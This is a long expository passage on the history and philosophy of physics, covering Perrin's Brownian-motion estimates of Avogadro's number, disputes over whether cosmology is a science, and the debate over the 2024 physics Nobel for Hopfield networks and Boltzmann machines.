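*Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) begins with a glass of water. The water looks still, and a heavy ball dropped into it falls straight down. But under a microscope, a grain about a thousandth of a millimetre across jitters in all directions and never stops. The botanist Robert Brown studied this motion in 1827 and found it in powdered minerals as well as in particles from pollen, so the grains did not have to be alive to move. According to the kinetic theory, the grain moves because water molecules hit it from every side and, on something so small, the hits do not quite cancel out.

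Physicists first tried to check this by measuring how fast the grains move. The theory gives a grain of that size a speed of several millimetres per second, and observers saw only a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. But a grain changes direction far too often for anyone to follow, so a path traced by eye cuts off nearly all the corners. Einstein instead asked how far a grain gets from its starting point in a given time. He reasoned as follows:

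1. Suppose that a force *F* pushes every grain the same way. Water resists the motion, and a grain of radius *a* settles into the steady speed *F*/(6πη*a*), where η is the viscosity of the water.
2. The grains pile up on one side, and their random motion carries some of them back. The diffusion coefficient *D* measures how readily they spread. If there are *n* grains per unit of volume, the two flows balance when *nF*/(6πη*a*) = *D* d*n*/d*x*.
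3. Einstein assumed that the grains exert a pressure just as gas molecules do. This pressure is *nRT*/*N*, where *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), *T* the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero, and *N* the number of molecules in a mole. (A mole of water is 18 grams, its molecular weight in grams.) The pressure holds the grains up against the force when *nF* = (*RT*/*N*) d*n*/d*x*.
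4. Dividing the second equation by the third removes *F* and gives *D* in terms of *N*.

A grain that moves at random has no preferred direction, so its average displacement is zero. The average of the squared displacement grows steadily with time. Writing *x* for the displacement along one chosen direction after a time *t*, and angle brackets for the average over many trials, Einstein obtained

$$\langle x^2 \rangle = 2Dt, \qquad D = \frac{RT}{6\pi\eta a N}$$

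Everything here except *N* is something that an experimenter can measure. Take grains with a radius of half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), in water at 17 °C, which is 290 kelvins. The viscosity of the water is 0.00108 pascal-seconds. Suppose that the squared displacements over one minute average 47 square micrometres, so that a typical grain has moved about 7 micrometres. Then

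$$N = \frac{RTt}{3\pi\eta a\langle x^2\rangle} = \frac{8.314 \times 290 \times 60}{3\pi \times (1.08\times10^{-3}) \times (5\times10^{-7}) \times (4.7\times10^{-11})} \approx 6.0\times10^{23}$$

The formula also explains why the measured speeds were wrong. Typical displacement grows with the square root of time, so a grain typically gets only twice as far in four minutes as in one. A grain that seems to move at 0.9 micrometres per second when checked every second seems to move at about 0.1 when checked every minute.

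### Perrin's grains

Einstein's formula assumes that the grains are spheres of known size. In an early test in Paris in 1908, Victor Henri filmed grains of rubber latex and found displacements several times larger than the formula predicted. Jean Perrin, a physical chemist at the Sorbonne, prepared his grains much more carefully. He used gamboge, a yellow pigment made from dried tree sap, which breaks up into tiny spheres when rubbed under water. He sorted the spheres by size by spinning them repeatedly in a centrifuge. After several months of work, he had obtained a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains from one kilogram of gamboge.

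He then measured their radius in three ways. He measured the length of a row of grains, counted the grains in a sample of known weight, and timed how fast a cloud of them sank. For the grains in his most careful series, the three results agreed to about one per cent.

In his first experiment, in 1908, Perrin counted grains at different heights instead of using the displacement formula. If grains behave like large molecules, they should thin out with height as the atmosphere does. Perrin put a drop of the mixture under a microscope that could focus on one thin layer at a time, and covered most of the view so that he saw few enough grains to count at a glance. At four heights, each 30 micrometres above the last, he found numbers in the proportion 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. A fall by the same factor at each step would give 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

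These figures are enough to estimate *N*. Air thins by half over almost 6 kilometres, and the grains did so over just under 30 micrometres. A grain in water must therefore weigh about 200 million times as much as an average molecule of air. A mole of air weighs 29 grams, so a mole of grains would weigh 5,800 tonnes in water. Each grain weighed about 8.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms in water, allowing for buoyancy, and dividing the weight of the mole by the weight of one grain gives 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Perrin's own calculation gave 7.05 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

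To measure the displacements, Perrin and his student Chaudesaigues marked a grain's position on squared paper every thirty seconds. Perrin also tested Einstein's formula for how the grains rotate. He made much larger spheres, about 13 micrometres across, with small flaws inside that let him see them turn. The formula predicted a typical turn of about 14 degrees in a minute, and he measured 14.5. Einstein had not expected such precision. In a letter quoted in the Einstein Papers, he told Perrin it was a stroke of luck for the subject that Perrin had taken it up.

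Perrin's grains provided the connection to observable things that Mach had found lacking in atoms. The same gas law held for air, for sugar dissolved in water and for grains visible through a microscope, so the idea of a molecule could now be extended step by step from what people could see, just as the idea of vibration was extended to the shortened rod.

When Perrin published his book *Les Atomes* in 1913, he listed more than a dozen values of *N*, some his own and some from other people's work. They included these:

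| What the experimenters measured | *N*, in units of 10<sup>23</sup> |
|---|---|
| How grains thin out with height | 6.83 |
| Displacement of grains | 6.88 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| Light and heat radiated by a hot black body | 6.4 |
| Helium given off by radium | 6.4 |

The modern value is 6.022, so Perrin's two best Brownian results were about 14 per cent too high. Robert Millikan got closer in 1913, with 6.06, by measuring the charge on oil drops.

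### What the agreement proved

A single measurement of *N* can't count against the molecular theory, because the formula turns any displacement of the grains into some number, and the theory alone doesn't determine in advance what that number should be. A second measurement, by a different method, tests the theory because it could give a different number. If molecules were only a way of speaking, there would be no reason for the rotation of gamboge spheres to give the same number as the glow of a furnace or the gas from a lump of radium. Each further method was another test, with no new constant to adjust. The agreement was therefore stronger evidence than a good fit to one set of data, which a theorist can often get by adding an assumption, as people had tried to do with the heat capacities.

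The methods were less independent than the list suggests. The first three rows all use Perrin's grains and assume that a grain behaves like a large molecule, so a mistake about that could have affected all of them. The methods based on radiation and radioactivity are better checks because they share little with the grain experiments. Sceptics had also seen estimates of molecular size agree before 1900 and had not been persuaded. By 1908 they had more precise numbers and a wider range of methods, and they could watch the fluctuations that Boltzmann's statistics implied and the old thermodynamics did not allow for.

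Ostwald gave up his opposition to atomic theory in the preface to a new edition of his textbook, published in English as *Outlines of General Chemistry* (Ostwald, 1912). He cited Thomson's work on counting ions in gases and the agreement of Brownian motion with the kinetic theory, which he credited above all to Perrin. He thought that together they entitled even a very careful scientist to say that experiments had shown matter to consist of atoms.

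Einstein later wrote, in a passage quoted in the Einstein Papers, that Brownian motion and Max Planck's work on radiation had convinced Ostwald and Mach that atoms were real. He was probably wrong about Mach. Planck had publicly attacked Mach's philosophy in 1908, insisting that atoms are as real as the planets. Mach answered in 1910 that if belief in atoms was so essential, he would rather give up being counted as a physicist, because he valued his freedom of thought more. Stefan Meyer, a colleague in Vienna, recalled that Mach once watched alpha particles make flashes on a screen and said he now believed in atoms, but Mach never said so in print.

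In *Atoms*, the English edition of his book, Perrin (1916) answers Mach's idea of science by distinguishing two kinds of scientific thinking. One is finding what familiar situations have in common, as a child does who knows that an object will drop when he lets go of it. The other is explaining complicated visible things by guessing at things that nobody can yet see. Mach had described the first kind well but had allowed the second only as a temporary aid. In the case of atoms, the second kind had led to measurements that nobody would otherwise have thought of making.

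Some philosophers still deny that Perrin proved that atoms exist. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that the usual story distorts both what Perrin did and why it mattered. In his view, the kinetic theory had been empirically incomplete because it included quantities, such as the mass of a molecule, that nobody could determine by measurement. A theory must provide ways to measure its quantities, and different ways must give the same value. Perrin met this requirement. But all his calculations assumed the molecular theory, so van Fraassen thinks they connected the theory firmly to observation without giving anyone a reason to believe in invisible particles.

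The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose account van Fraassen criticises, had argued that so many unrelated experiments could not agree by chance and that molecules must be the common cause of their results. A defender of Salmon can grant that Perrin assumed molecules in every calculation, but reply that the assumption did not guarantee matching answers, and that if it was false, the match still needs explaining. Van Fraassen does not accept that every such regularity needs to be explained by hidden causes, and no further measurement of *N* would settle that disagreement. Both sides can cite Ostwald's preface, which first refers to experimental proof that matter is made of atoms, but then says only that the atomic hypothesis had become "a scientifically well-founded theory".

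## Cosmology: can there be a physics of one universe?

Perrin could prepare a fresh batch of grains whenever he doubted a result, but cosmologists can't prepare another universe, heat this one up or run it again from the beginning. Because of such difficulties, some scientists and philosophers concluded for much of the twentieth century that cosmology was not a science. Their criticism was broader than most of what Faraday and Boltzmann had faced, which was aimed at an explanation rather than a whole subject.

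Modern cosmology began in 1917, when Einstein applied general relativity, his theory of gravity, to the entire universe. In his model, the universe neither grew nor shrank. In 1929, Edwin Hubble reported that light from distant galaxies arrives redder than it set out, and that the more distant the galaxy, the redder its light becomes. Most cosmologists concluded that the universe is expanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmology*, they had settled by the end of 1931 on an expanding model by the Belgian astronomer Georges Lemaître, but their agreement lasted less than a year.

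### Dingle's attack on "cosmythology"

The Oxford astrophysicist E. A. Milne wanted to explain the expansion of the universe by something simpler than general relativity. He assumed the cosmological principle, which holds that observers everywhere in the universe see the same general picture. Suppose that three galaxies lie in a row at equal distances, and that people in the first see the second receding at 1,000 kilometres per second. The principle implies that people in the second see the third receding at the same speed. People in the first must then see the third, which is twice as far away, receding at 2,000 kilometres per second. This simple addition holds only at speeds well below that of light. Speed is therefore proportional to distance, as Hubble had found. But the argument doesn't give the speed itself, which might have been zero, and it can't show that the universe is the same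 everywhere.

Milne went much further and claimed that one could derive the laws of dynamics by reason alone. Arthur Eddington, the Cambridge astronomer, thought he could calculate the number of particles in the universe without observing any. His answer was exactly 2 × 136 × 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>79</sup>.

On 8 May 1937, *Nature* published "Modern Aristotelianism", an attack by the astrophysicist Herbert Dingle on Milne, Eddington and the quantum physicist Paul Dirac. Dingle held that science starts from what the senses observe and admits only general principles reached by induction, or generalising from observed cases. In his view, the three men started from principles they had made up. *Visions of Revolutions* (2011) reports that he called the result a "pseudo-science of invertebrate cosmythology". Willem de Sitter had made a calmer version of the point in 1934, remarking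 that we have no means of asking observers on faraway stars what they see.

*Nature* invited replies and printed them on 12 June, together with Dingle's rejoinder, *Deductive and Inductive Methods in Science* (1937). According to a reader's letter in Physics Today's *Readers elaborate on fashion and truth, fact and theory*, the contributors other than Dingle's three targets split about evenly. Harold Jeffreys, who took Dingle's side, observed that anyone can define a flat triangle with three equal sides and a right angle, but defining one doesn't make it exist. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane replied that Milne had used experience after all, because the cosmological principle would have seemed fantastic to Aristotle and became plausible only when astronomers found that the Sun is one star among a great many. The mathematician William McCrea thought that a true follower of Galileo would wait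 and see whether the derivations worked.

Dirac's idea shows what McCrea had in mind. The electric attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10<sup>39</sup> times as strong as the gravitational attraction between them. The age of the universe, divided by the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus, was also near 10<sup>39</sup> by the estimates of the day. Dirac suspected that this was no accident. The second number grows as the universe ages, so the two can stay roughly equal only if the first grows too, and he proposed that gravity slowly weakens. In 1937 the change would have been roughly one part in two billion a year, far too small to measure. Physicists have since timed laser pulses to the Moon and back and found that any change in the strength of gravity is below about one part in a trillion a year. Dirac's proposal was wrong, at least in this form, but it was a claim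 about nature that a measurement could refute.

The physicist C. G. Darwin defended Dirac by noting that Maxwell had also guessed at a law from a numerical coincidence when he identified light with electromagnetic waves. Maxwell's coincidence was much closer, since his two speeds agreed to 1.3 per cent and Dirac was content to be within a factor of ten or so. But Darwin was right that a guess's origin doesn't make it illegitimate.

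Dingle had a better case against Milne. In his rejoinder he singled out Milne's answer to whether the galaxies are really receding. Milne had imagined a rigid bar reaching from us to a distant galaxy and asked whether the galaxy would pull away from the end of the bar. He had written that it would if we "deem" the bar rigid on one scale of time and length, but not if we deem it rigid on another. Dingle objected that this was a result about definitions, and that astronomers learned nothing about the galaxies from it.

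Milne later conceded that nobody could deduce physics completely without reference to phenomena, but cosmologists kept the cosmological principle. Howard Robertson and Arthur Walker used it to derive the general formula for distances in an expanding universe, which is still standard. They treated the principle as a hypothesis with consequences to check. Dingle's rule would have forbidden this approach, which is ordinary practice today.

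### No sample of universes

Dingle also made a more lasting version of his complaint, which didn't depend on Milne's excesses. In 1950 he argued that we can observe only part of the universe, so anyone who describes the whole must supplement induction with philosophy. *Discussion on Some Philosophical Problems of Cosmology* (1951) records how the philosopher Stephen Toulmin took up Dingle's distinction between universal laws and laws of the universe as a whole. We can test the law of gravitation, which is universal, on any apple or moon, but we have only one universe on which to test a claim about the whole, such as "Space has a positive curvature."

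This makes it hard to tell laws from accidents. Someone who drops a hundred stones can see that they all accelerate at the same rate, which is a law, and that they started from different heights, which is not. If a cosmologist finds that the early universe was very smooth, is that a law or just how this universe happened to start? *Logic of Cosmology Revisited* notes that people often conclude from this that cosmology can only describe and narrate, as a historian does, and can't find laws. (A researcher who trains a neural network can at least train it again from a different start.)

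The objection is weaker than it looks, because even a single universe has many parts. Cosmologists can compare millions of galaxies, and they can observe the past directly because light from distant objects left them long ago. They can't experiment on the universe, but nobody experiments on stars either, and few people doubt that the study of stars is a science. Cosmologists can also test the extension of a local law to the whole universe by working out what else should follow and looking for it. In the 1950s, though, they had very few observations to work with.

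### Whitrow against Bondi

Hubble's measurements also implied that the universe was younger than the Earth, because running the expansion backwards at his rate brings all the galaxies together a little under two billion years ago. In 1948, Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle, working in Cambridge, proposed that the universe has no beginning and looks the same on average at all times and in all places. In their theory, new matter forms to fill the gaps as the galaxies separate. Their rivals held that the universe had evolved from a hot, dense beginning, which Hoyle called the big bang.

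The steady-state theory requires very little new matter. If distances grow at the rate *H*, volumes grow at 3*H*, so matter must appear at the rate 3*H*ρ to keep the density ρ constant. With today's value of *H*, 2.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> per second, and a density equivalent to five hydrogen atoms per cubic metre, this comes to about one atom per cubic metre every billion years, too little for any laboratory to detect. The philosopher Mario Bunge nevertheless dismissed the theory as "science-fiction cosmology", because its proponents had introduced the creation of matter just to make it work.

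Gerald Whitrow, a former collaborator of Milne's, had defended cosmology against Dingle in 1937. By 1953 he had become a sceptic. In a debate with Bondi, Whitrow and Bondi (1953), in *Is Physical Cosmology a Science?*, he answered the question in the title with a no. The debate survives in later summaries such as Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025), in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, and *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History* (2012). Whitrow's argument went roughly as follows:

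1. Opinion and personal taste have no place in science, so scientists in a genuine science come to agree.
2. Cosmologists choose between theories partly by taste.
3. Cosmology is therefore not a science, and since its subject is unique, it probably never will be.

Whitrow was right about the role of taste. George McVittie, who worked on both general relativity and Milne's theory, had written in 1934 that the choice between them was almost entirely a matter of taste, because no experiment could distinguish them. But Whitrow demanded too much agreement before a field could count as a science. Bondi gave the example of virus research, where experts disagreed but nobody questioned that they were scientists. Ferreira and colleagues add that revolutions have repeatedly broken the consensus in fields that everyone accepts as sciences. Whitrow also gave no good reason why the disagreement should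 be permanent. Having only one universe doesn't mean that no observation can decide between two theories of it.

Bondi's reply used the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it:

1. A subject is a science if its theories are falsifiable and its practitioners agree that observation settles their disputes.
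2. Cosmological theories are falsifiable, and cosmologists do agree on this.
3. Cosmology is therefore a science.

Observations that the universe is expanding had already ruled out Einstein's static universe. Bondi's own theory was also very risky. Because he proposed that the universe never changes overall, a single clear "fossil", his word for a sign that it was once different, would refute the theory.

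Bondi's test is too easy to pass. An astrologer who predicts that you will break your leg on Tuesday has also made a falsifiable claim. Popper's test doesn't set how much evidence a subject needs before its theories deserve any confidence, and cosmology had hardly any evidence. The cosmologist James Peebles later described the subject in the early 1960s as, in effect, "a science with two or three numbers", which he found dismal.

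Agreeing to let observation decide also doesn't help much when the observations are bad. If radio sources of equal power fill space evenly, a telescope that can detect sources four times fainter sees twice as far and finds eight times as many. In a steady-state universe it should find less than eight times as many, because the expansion weakens the signals from far away. In 1955, the Cambridge radio astronomer Martin Ryle announced a count that corresponded to about 64 times as many, and said it ruled out the steady-state theory. Astronomers in Sydney then surveyed part of the same sky and couldn't find most of his sources. Ryle's group improved its methods, and by 1961 the figure had fallen to about twelve. This was still too many for the steady-state theory, and it suggested that radio sources were more common in the past. But Ryle's earlier error gave Bondi and Hoyle some excuse for not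 giving up the theory.

### Three and a half degrees

In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to account for all the noise in a large horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. Radio engineers express noise as the temperature of an object that would give off the same amount. Pointed straight up, at a wavelength of 7.35 centimetres, the antenna gave 6.7 kelvins. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 of these, and the antenna itself and the ground for about 0.9. This left

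$$6.7 - 2.3 - 0.9 = 3.5 \text{ K}$$

with an error of 1.0 either way. The excess was the same in every direction and in every season, so it didn't come from the Sun or our galaxy. Penzias and Wilson even cleared out the pigeons that had nested in the horn, which made little difference.

In 1965, a Princeton group under Robert Dicke, which was building a receiver to look for such a signal, explained it. If the universe began hot and dense, it was once full of glowing gas, and the glow should still be around, much cooled by the expansion. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted this in 1948 and put the present temperature at about 5 kelvins. Ferreira and colleagues call the agreement with the measured value strikingly close. That is fair to Alpher and Herman, but their colleague George Gamow also published estimates as high as 50 kelvins, so predicting that the radiation existed was a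 more impressive success than predicting its temperature.

Helium was another fossil. In the first minutes of a hot big bang, nuclear reactions should have left about one neutron for every seven protons, or two for every fourteen. The two neutrons join two of the protons to make a helium nucleus with a mass of four, and the other twelve protons remain as hydrogen. So helium should make up 4/16, or a quarter, of the mass of ordinary matter. Astronomers found about this much, which was more than stars had had time to make.

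Kragh (2012), in *Eight Physicists and Astronomers*, writes that the discovery of the radiation made the classical steady-state theory impossible. Strictly, though, a measurement at one wavelength couldn't rule out another source. The radio counts, the helium and the radiation together convinced most astronomers, because all three were expected from a hot beginning, while the steady-state theory needed a separate explanation for each. Hoyle kept trying, and suggested that tiny iron needles in space had absorbed starlight and re-emitted it as microwaves.

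The spectrum, or the amount of radiation at each wavelength, offered a stricter test. Matter and radiation in a hot, dense gas exchange energy until the radiation has a black-body spectrum, which depends only on temperature. In Planck's formula, the average number of photons at a frequency ν is

$$n = \frac{1}{e^{h\nu/kT} - 1}$$

where *T* is the temperature, and *h* and *k* are constants of nature. When the universe doubles in size, every wave stretches to twice its length, so ν halves. If *T* halves too, ν/*T* stays the same and so does *n*. The expansion therefore cools a black-body spectrum without spoiling its shape. Gas at 3,000 kelvins released the radiation, and distances have since grown about 1,100 times, which gives 2.7 kelvins. Light from many sources at different distances would be a mixture of temperatures, and a mixture doesn't fit the formula.

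The atmosphere blocks much of this spectrum, so NASA launched the Cosmic Background Explorer, or COBE, in November 1989. The first result, announced in January 1990, used nine minutes of data. The curve matched a black body at 2.735 ± 0.06 kelvins and never departed from it by more than 1 per cent of the peak. The final analysis gave 2.725 ± 0.002 kelvins, with typical departures below 50 parts per million. Most cosmologists had already rejected the steady state theory by then, but the close match made it very hard to believe that iron needles had produced the spectrum.

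In 1992, the COBE team also reported that the temperature varies across the sky by about one part in 100,000. Here the one-universe objection comes back with a number attached. Cosmologists sort these variations by angular size and label each size with a whole number *l*, which is larger for finer detail. Theories predict the average strength at each size over many possible universes. Our sky supplies only 2*l* + 1 independent samples, so even a perfect instrument leaves an uncertainty of

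$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2l+1}}$$

The uncertainty from having only one universe to observe is 63 per cent for the broadest pattern that cosmologists use, *l* = 2, and about 3 per cent for details a fraction of a degree across, around *l* = 1,000. Averaging over neighbouring sizes reduces the second figure further. Cosmologists can therefore calculate which measurements the lack of a second universe spoils and which it hardly affects.

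### Admission to the physics prize

Alfred Nobel's will of 1895 provided for a prize in physics and did not mention astronomy. Hubble, who died in 1953, never won one. Neither did George Ellery Hale, who discovered magnetic fields in sunspots and whom several people had nominated. The awards don't fit very well with the popular story that Hubble campaigned for astronomy to count as physics and that the prize committee suddenly changed its rule, just too late for him. Hans Bethe won in 1967 for his work on nuclear reactions, especially those that power stars, and Ryle and Antony Hewish did not win until 1974, in what historians usually count as the first prize for astronomical observation. The awards alone can't show whether the committee had a formal rule against astronomers or preferred laboratory physics.

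Cosmology followed in 1978, when Penzias and Wilson shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. The committee honoured them for discovering the cosmic microwave background, a measurement that physicists could admire whatever they thought of the big bang. John Mather and George Smoot won in 2006 for the COBE results, and three astronomers won in 2011 for finding that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. No theorist of the universe as a whole won until 2019, when Peebles received half the prize. Five years later, the committee extended the scope of physics in another direction by honouring work on neural networks. The prizes are evidence of what an influential group of physicists accepted, and by this measure they accepted the observations some decades before the theory.

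None of the critics had denied that galaxies are made of matter or that gravity moves them. In the terms used earlier, cosmology was always physics by subject, and the critics disputed its method. Critics of the neural network research make the opposite complaint, that it applies the methods of physics to a subject outside physics.

### What remained in dispute

In *The Case Against Cosmology* (2000), the astronomer Michael Disney argued that cosmologists had grossly overstated their achievements. He wrote that they relied on very little data, and that observations of distant objects are hard to make and harder to interpret. *Laudatores Temporis Acti, or Why Cosmology is Alive and Well* replied that Disney had made historical and philosophical mistakes, and that cosmology had firmer foundations than he acknowledged.

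Later observations supported the reply. Two further satellites, WMAP and Planck, mapped the background radiation in fine detail and confirmed predictions from the 1980s about the relative strength of its ripples. Ferreira and colleagues say that cosmologists can now determine several basic quantities to better than 1 per cent. But Disney's warning still applies in some areas. The expansion rate that cosmologists infer from the background radiation is about 67 kilometres per second for each megaparsec (3.26 million light years) of distance, while a leading method based on exploding stars gives about 73. The gap is several times the stated errors, so either someone has underestimated an error or the standard model is incomplete.

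The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk raised a different worry in *Nature* in 2014. Some theorists had suggested that a theory need not face experimental tests if it was elegant and explained enough. Ellis and Silk thought this would damage science. Among their targets was the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of a huge number, most of which we could never observe. The physicist Sean Carroll has replied that we should judge a theory by how well it accounts for what we do observe. No one outside a black hole can observe its interior, but physicists accept what general relativity implies about it because the theory has passed tests elsewhere. Carroll's principle is reasonable, but it supports the multiverse only if the theories that imply a multiverse pass comparable tests, and so far they haven't.

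Even the parts of cosmology that have passed their tests are incomplete in a way that Mach would have recognised. The standard model includes dark matter, dark energy and inflation, an early burst of rapid expansion. Ferreira and colleagues point out that cosmologists put these into their equations as forms of energy with the properties needed to match observations, much as thermodynamics describes heat without mentioning molecules. Physicists eventually found the molecules, but Ferreira and colleagues fear that evidence may never reveal what dark energy or the cause of inflation is made of, because many different microscopic theories would produce the same observations.

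## The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics: was neural-network research physics?

In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, and several physicists immediately objected that the work wasn't physics. Hopfield is a physicist who had studied crystals and then proteins before turning to the brain. Hinton had trained in experimental psychology and artificial intelligence. The Academy cited their "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The main ones were a model of memory that Hopfield published in 1982 and the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton and his colleagues developed from it over the next three years.

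### A memory that runs downhill

Hopfield's network recalls a memory by settling into a state of low energy. Each unit *i* has a state *s*<sub>i</sub>, either +1 or −1, and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of its connection to unit *j*. Each pair of units contributes −*w*<sub>ij</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub> to the energy *E*. The units update one at a time. Unit *i* adds up its inputs from the others, *h*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub>, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The part of *E* that involves unit *i* equals −*s*<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>i</sub>, which is lowest when *s*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>i</sub> have the same sign. An update therefore never raises the energy, and the network must eventually come to rest. This argument works only if each connection is equally strong in both directions, which isn't true of real neurons.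 Bialek says Hopfield made progress by taking a step backward and studying this simpler case.

To store a pattern, Hopfield set each connection to the product of the two units' values in the pattern. Take four units and the pattern (+, +, −, −). The connection between units 1 and 2 is then +1, as is the one between units 3 and 4, and the other four connections are −1. No unit connects to itself. Recall works as follows:

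1. In the stored pattern, all six pairs of units agree with their connections, so each pair contributes −1 and the energy is −6.
2. Flip the first unit, which gives (−, +, −, −). The three pairs that include it now contribute +1 each, and the other three still contribute −1, so the energy is 0.
3. Update the first unit. It receives (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, which is positive, so it becomes +1 again and the energy falls back to −6.

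The network would have left any of the other three units unchanged, so it repairs the pattern even though the input doesn't mark which unit is wrong. But it can't repair every error, because the reversed pattern (−, −, +, +) also has an energy of −6. Reversing every unit leaves all the products the same. If the first two units are both wrong, the network ends up in either the pattern or its reverse, depending on which unit updates first.

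Hopfield stored several patterns by adding their products together, so the strength of every connection depends on all the patterns. His 1982 paper used a network of 30 units, which has 435 connections, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). He also tried 100 units, but that was too many for his computer.

### Temperature and hidden units

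A Hopfield network settles in a nearby valley of the energy even if there is a much deeper valley further off. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former doctoral student of Hopfield's, let the units sometimes move uphill at random. In the long run, such a network visits each state with a probability given by a formula that Boltzmann had used for gases:

$$P(s) \propto e^{-E(s)/T}$$

*T* is the temperature in a gas, but in a Boltzmann machine it is only a number that sets how often the network moves to a higher-energy state. With *T* = 2, the four-unit network would spend about 20 times as long (*e*<sup>6/2</sup>) in the stored pattern as in the same pattern with the first unit flipped. As *T* approaches zero, the machine's update rule approaches Hopfield's.

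The machine also has a different purpose from Hopfield's. It learns what a set of examples, such as many handwritten 3s, have in common, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. To do this, it needs hidden units, which don't represent any part of the data. Suppose the values of three visible units always multiply to +1, so that the allowed patterns are (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +). Any two of the units look like independent coin tosses, so connections between pairs of visible units can't capture the rule, but hidden units connected to all three can.

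During training, the machine compares two averages for every pair of units, one with the visible units held to the examples and the other with the whole network running freely:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{examples}} - \langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{free}}$$

A connection grows if its two units agree more often when the examples are present than when they are absent. Each small change requires two long simulations, so the original machine was too slow for most practical uses.

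Today's networks are trained mostly by gradient descent with backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating the gradient through many layers. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, doesn't come from statistical physics. In 2006, Hinton used a simplified Boltzmann machine to give deep networks good starting parameters, but within a few years faster processors had made this step unnecessary. He called these machines "historical enzymes" in his Nobel lecture, and Bialek considers large language models "very far" from both designs the prize honoured.

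### How many memories fit

Physicists soon used the connection between Hopfield's network and physical systems to work out how many memories such a network can hold. This makes the case for calling his work physics stronger than if he had only borrowed the word "energy".

Memories interfere because they share the same connections. Suppose a network of *N* units holds *p* random patterns and is currently in one of them. That pattern pushes each unit toward its correct state with a strength of about *N*, while the other patterns together add a random push of about √(*Np*). If *p* is 0.138*N*, the correct push is about 2.7 times as strong as a typical random one, and only about one unit in 280 will flip. But each flipped unit changes what all the others receive, so errors can cause further errors, which this simple estimate doesn't account for.

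Physicists knew a similar problem from spin glasses. These are magnetic materials in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others opposite ways, more or less at random, so that usually no arrangement suits every pair. In the 1970s, physicists had developed methods for calculating how such materials behave on average. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, applied these methods to Hopfield's network. They wrote α for *p*/*N* and *m* for the match between the network's final state and a stored pattern, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. At zero temperature they found

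$$m = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right)$$

Here erf is a standard S-shaped function, and *r* measures the interference from the other patterns. *r* grows with the errors, reaching about 1.5 when α is 0.138. Beyond that point no solution gives a good match, and memory fails suddenly. If errors didn't feed back into the interference, *r* would stay at 1, and *m* would shrink smoothly as the number of patterns grew, reaching zero at an α of about 0.64.

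At the limit, only about 1.5 per cent of the units are wrong. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 patterns, with about 15 units wrong in each, but if it holds many more it can't recall any of them. This also resolved an apparent contradiction between two earlier results. Hopfield had put the limit at 0.1 to 0.2 patterns per unit, allowing some errors, while two other researchers had proved that the limit for recall without any errors was *N*/(2 ln *N*), or about 72 patterns for 1,000 units.

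Amit and his colleagues used the replica method, which averages over several imaginary copies of a system and then sets the number of copies to zero. This did not amount to a proof, and at low temperatures their version implied a slightly negative entropy, which is impossible for such a system. They expected that correcting this would raise the limit only slightly, if at all. Even so, they had predicted a sudden change at a definite number, which anyone with a computer could check.

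Physicists later applied these methods to learning as well as memory. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes, AI, and the convergence* credits physicists with first identifying double descent, one of the phenomena Liu lists.

### The committee's reasons

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) claims that neural networks extend physics to "phenomena of life as well as computation". Much of its case is mathematical. The committee points out that Hopfield's network shares its energy formula with magnets, and that his formula for *h*<sub>i</sub> also describes the magnetic field that the other atoms in a solid produce at a given atom. Hopfield had also asked a physicist's question, whether memory, like many collective properties of matter, could be independent of microscopic details. In 1984 he showed that his network still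 worked when its units could take intermediate values, so its abilities didn't depend on restricting them to two states.

The committee also listed ways physicists use neural networks. Particle physicists used them in the analysis that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and astronomers used them to make an image of the Milky Way from neutrinos. Ellen Moons, the committee's chair, stressed such benefits in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). Usefulness to physicists is a good reason to award a prize, but it is a poor reason to call the work physics, since physicists also depend on statistics and electronic computers.

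### Did they discover anything about nature?

Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote that it was "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", in a post quoted in Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*. The essay *Artificial Intelligence Didn’t Deserve the Physics Nobel Prize* argues that physicists try to understand why the natural world is as it is, whereas neural networks only find statistical patterns in data. *Congratulations to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton!* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, notes that theorists rarely win the prize until someone has tested their ideas against nature, but Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines exist as computer simulations.

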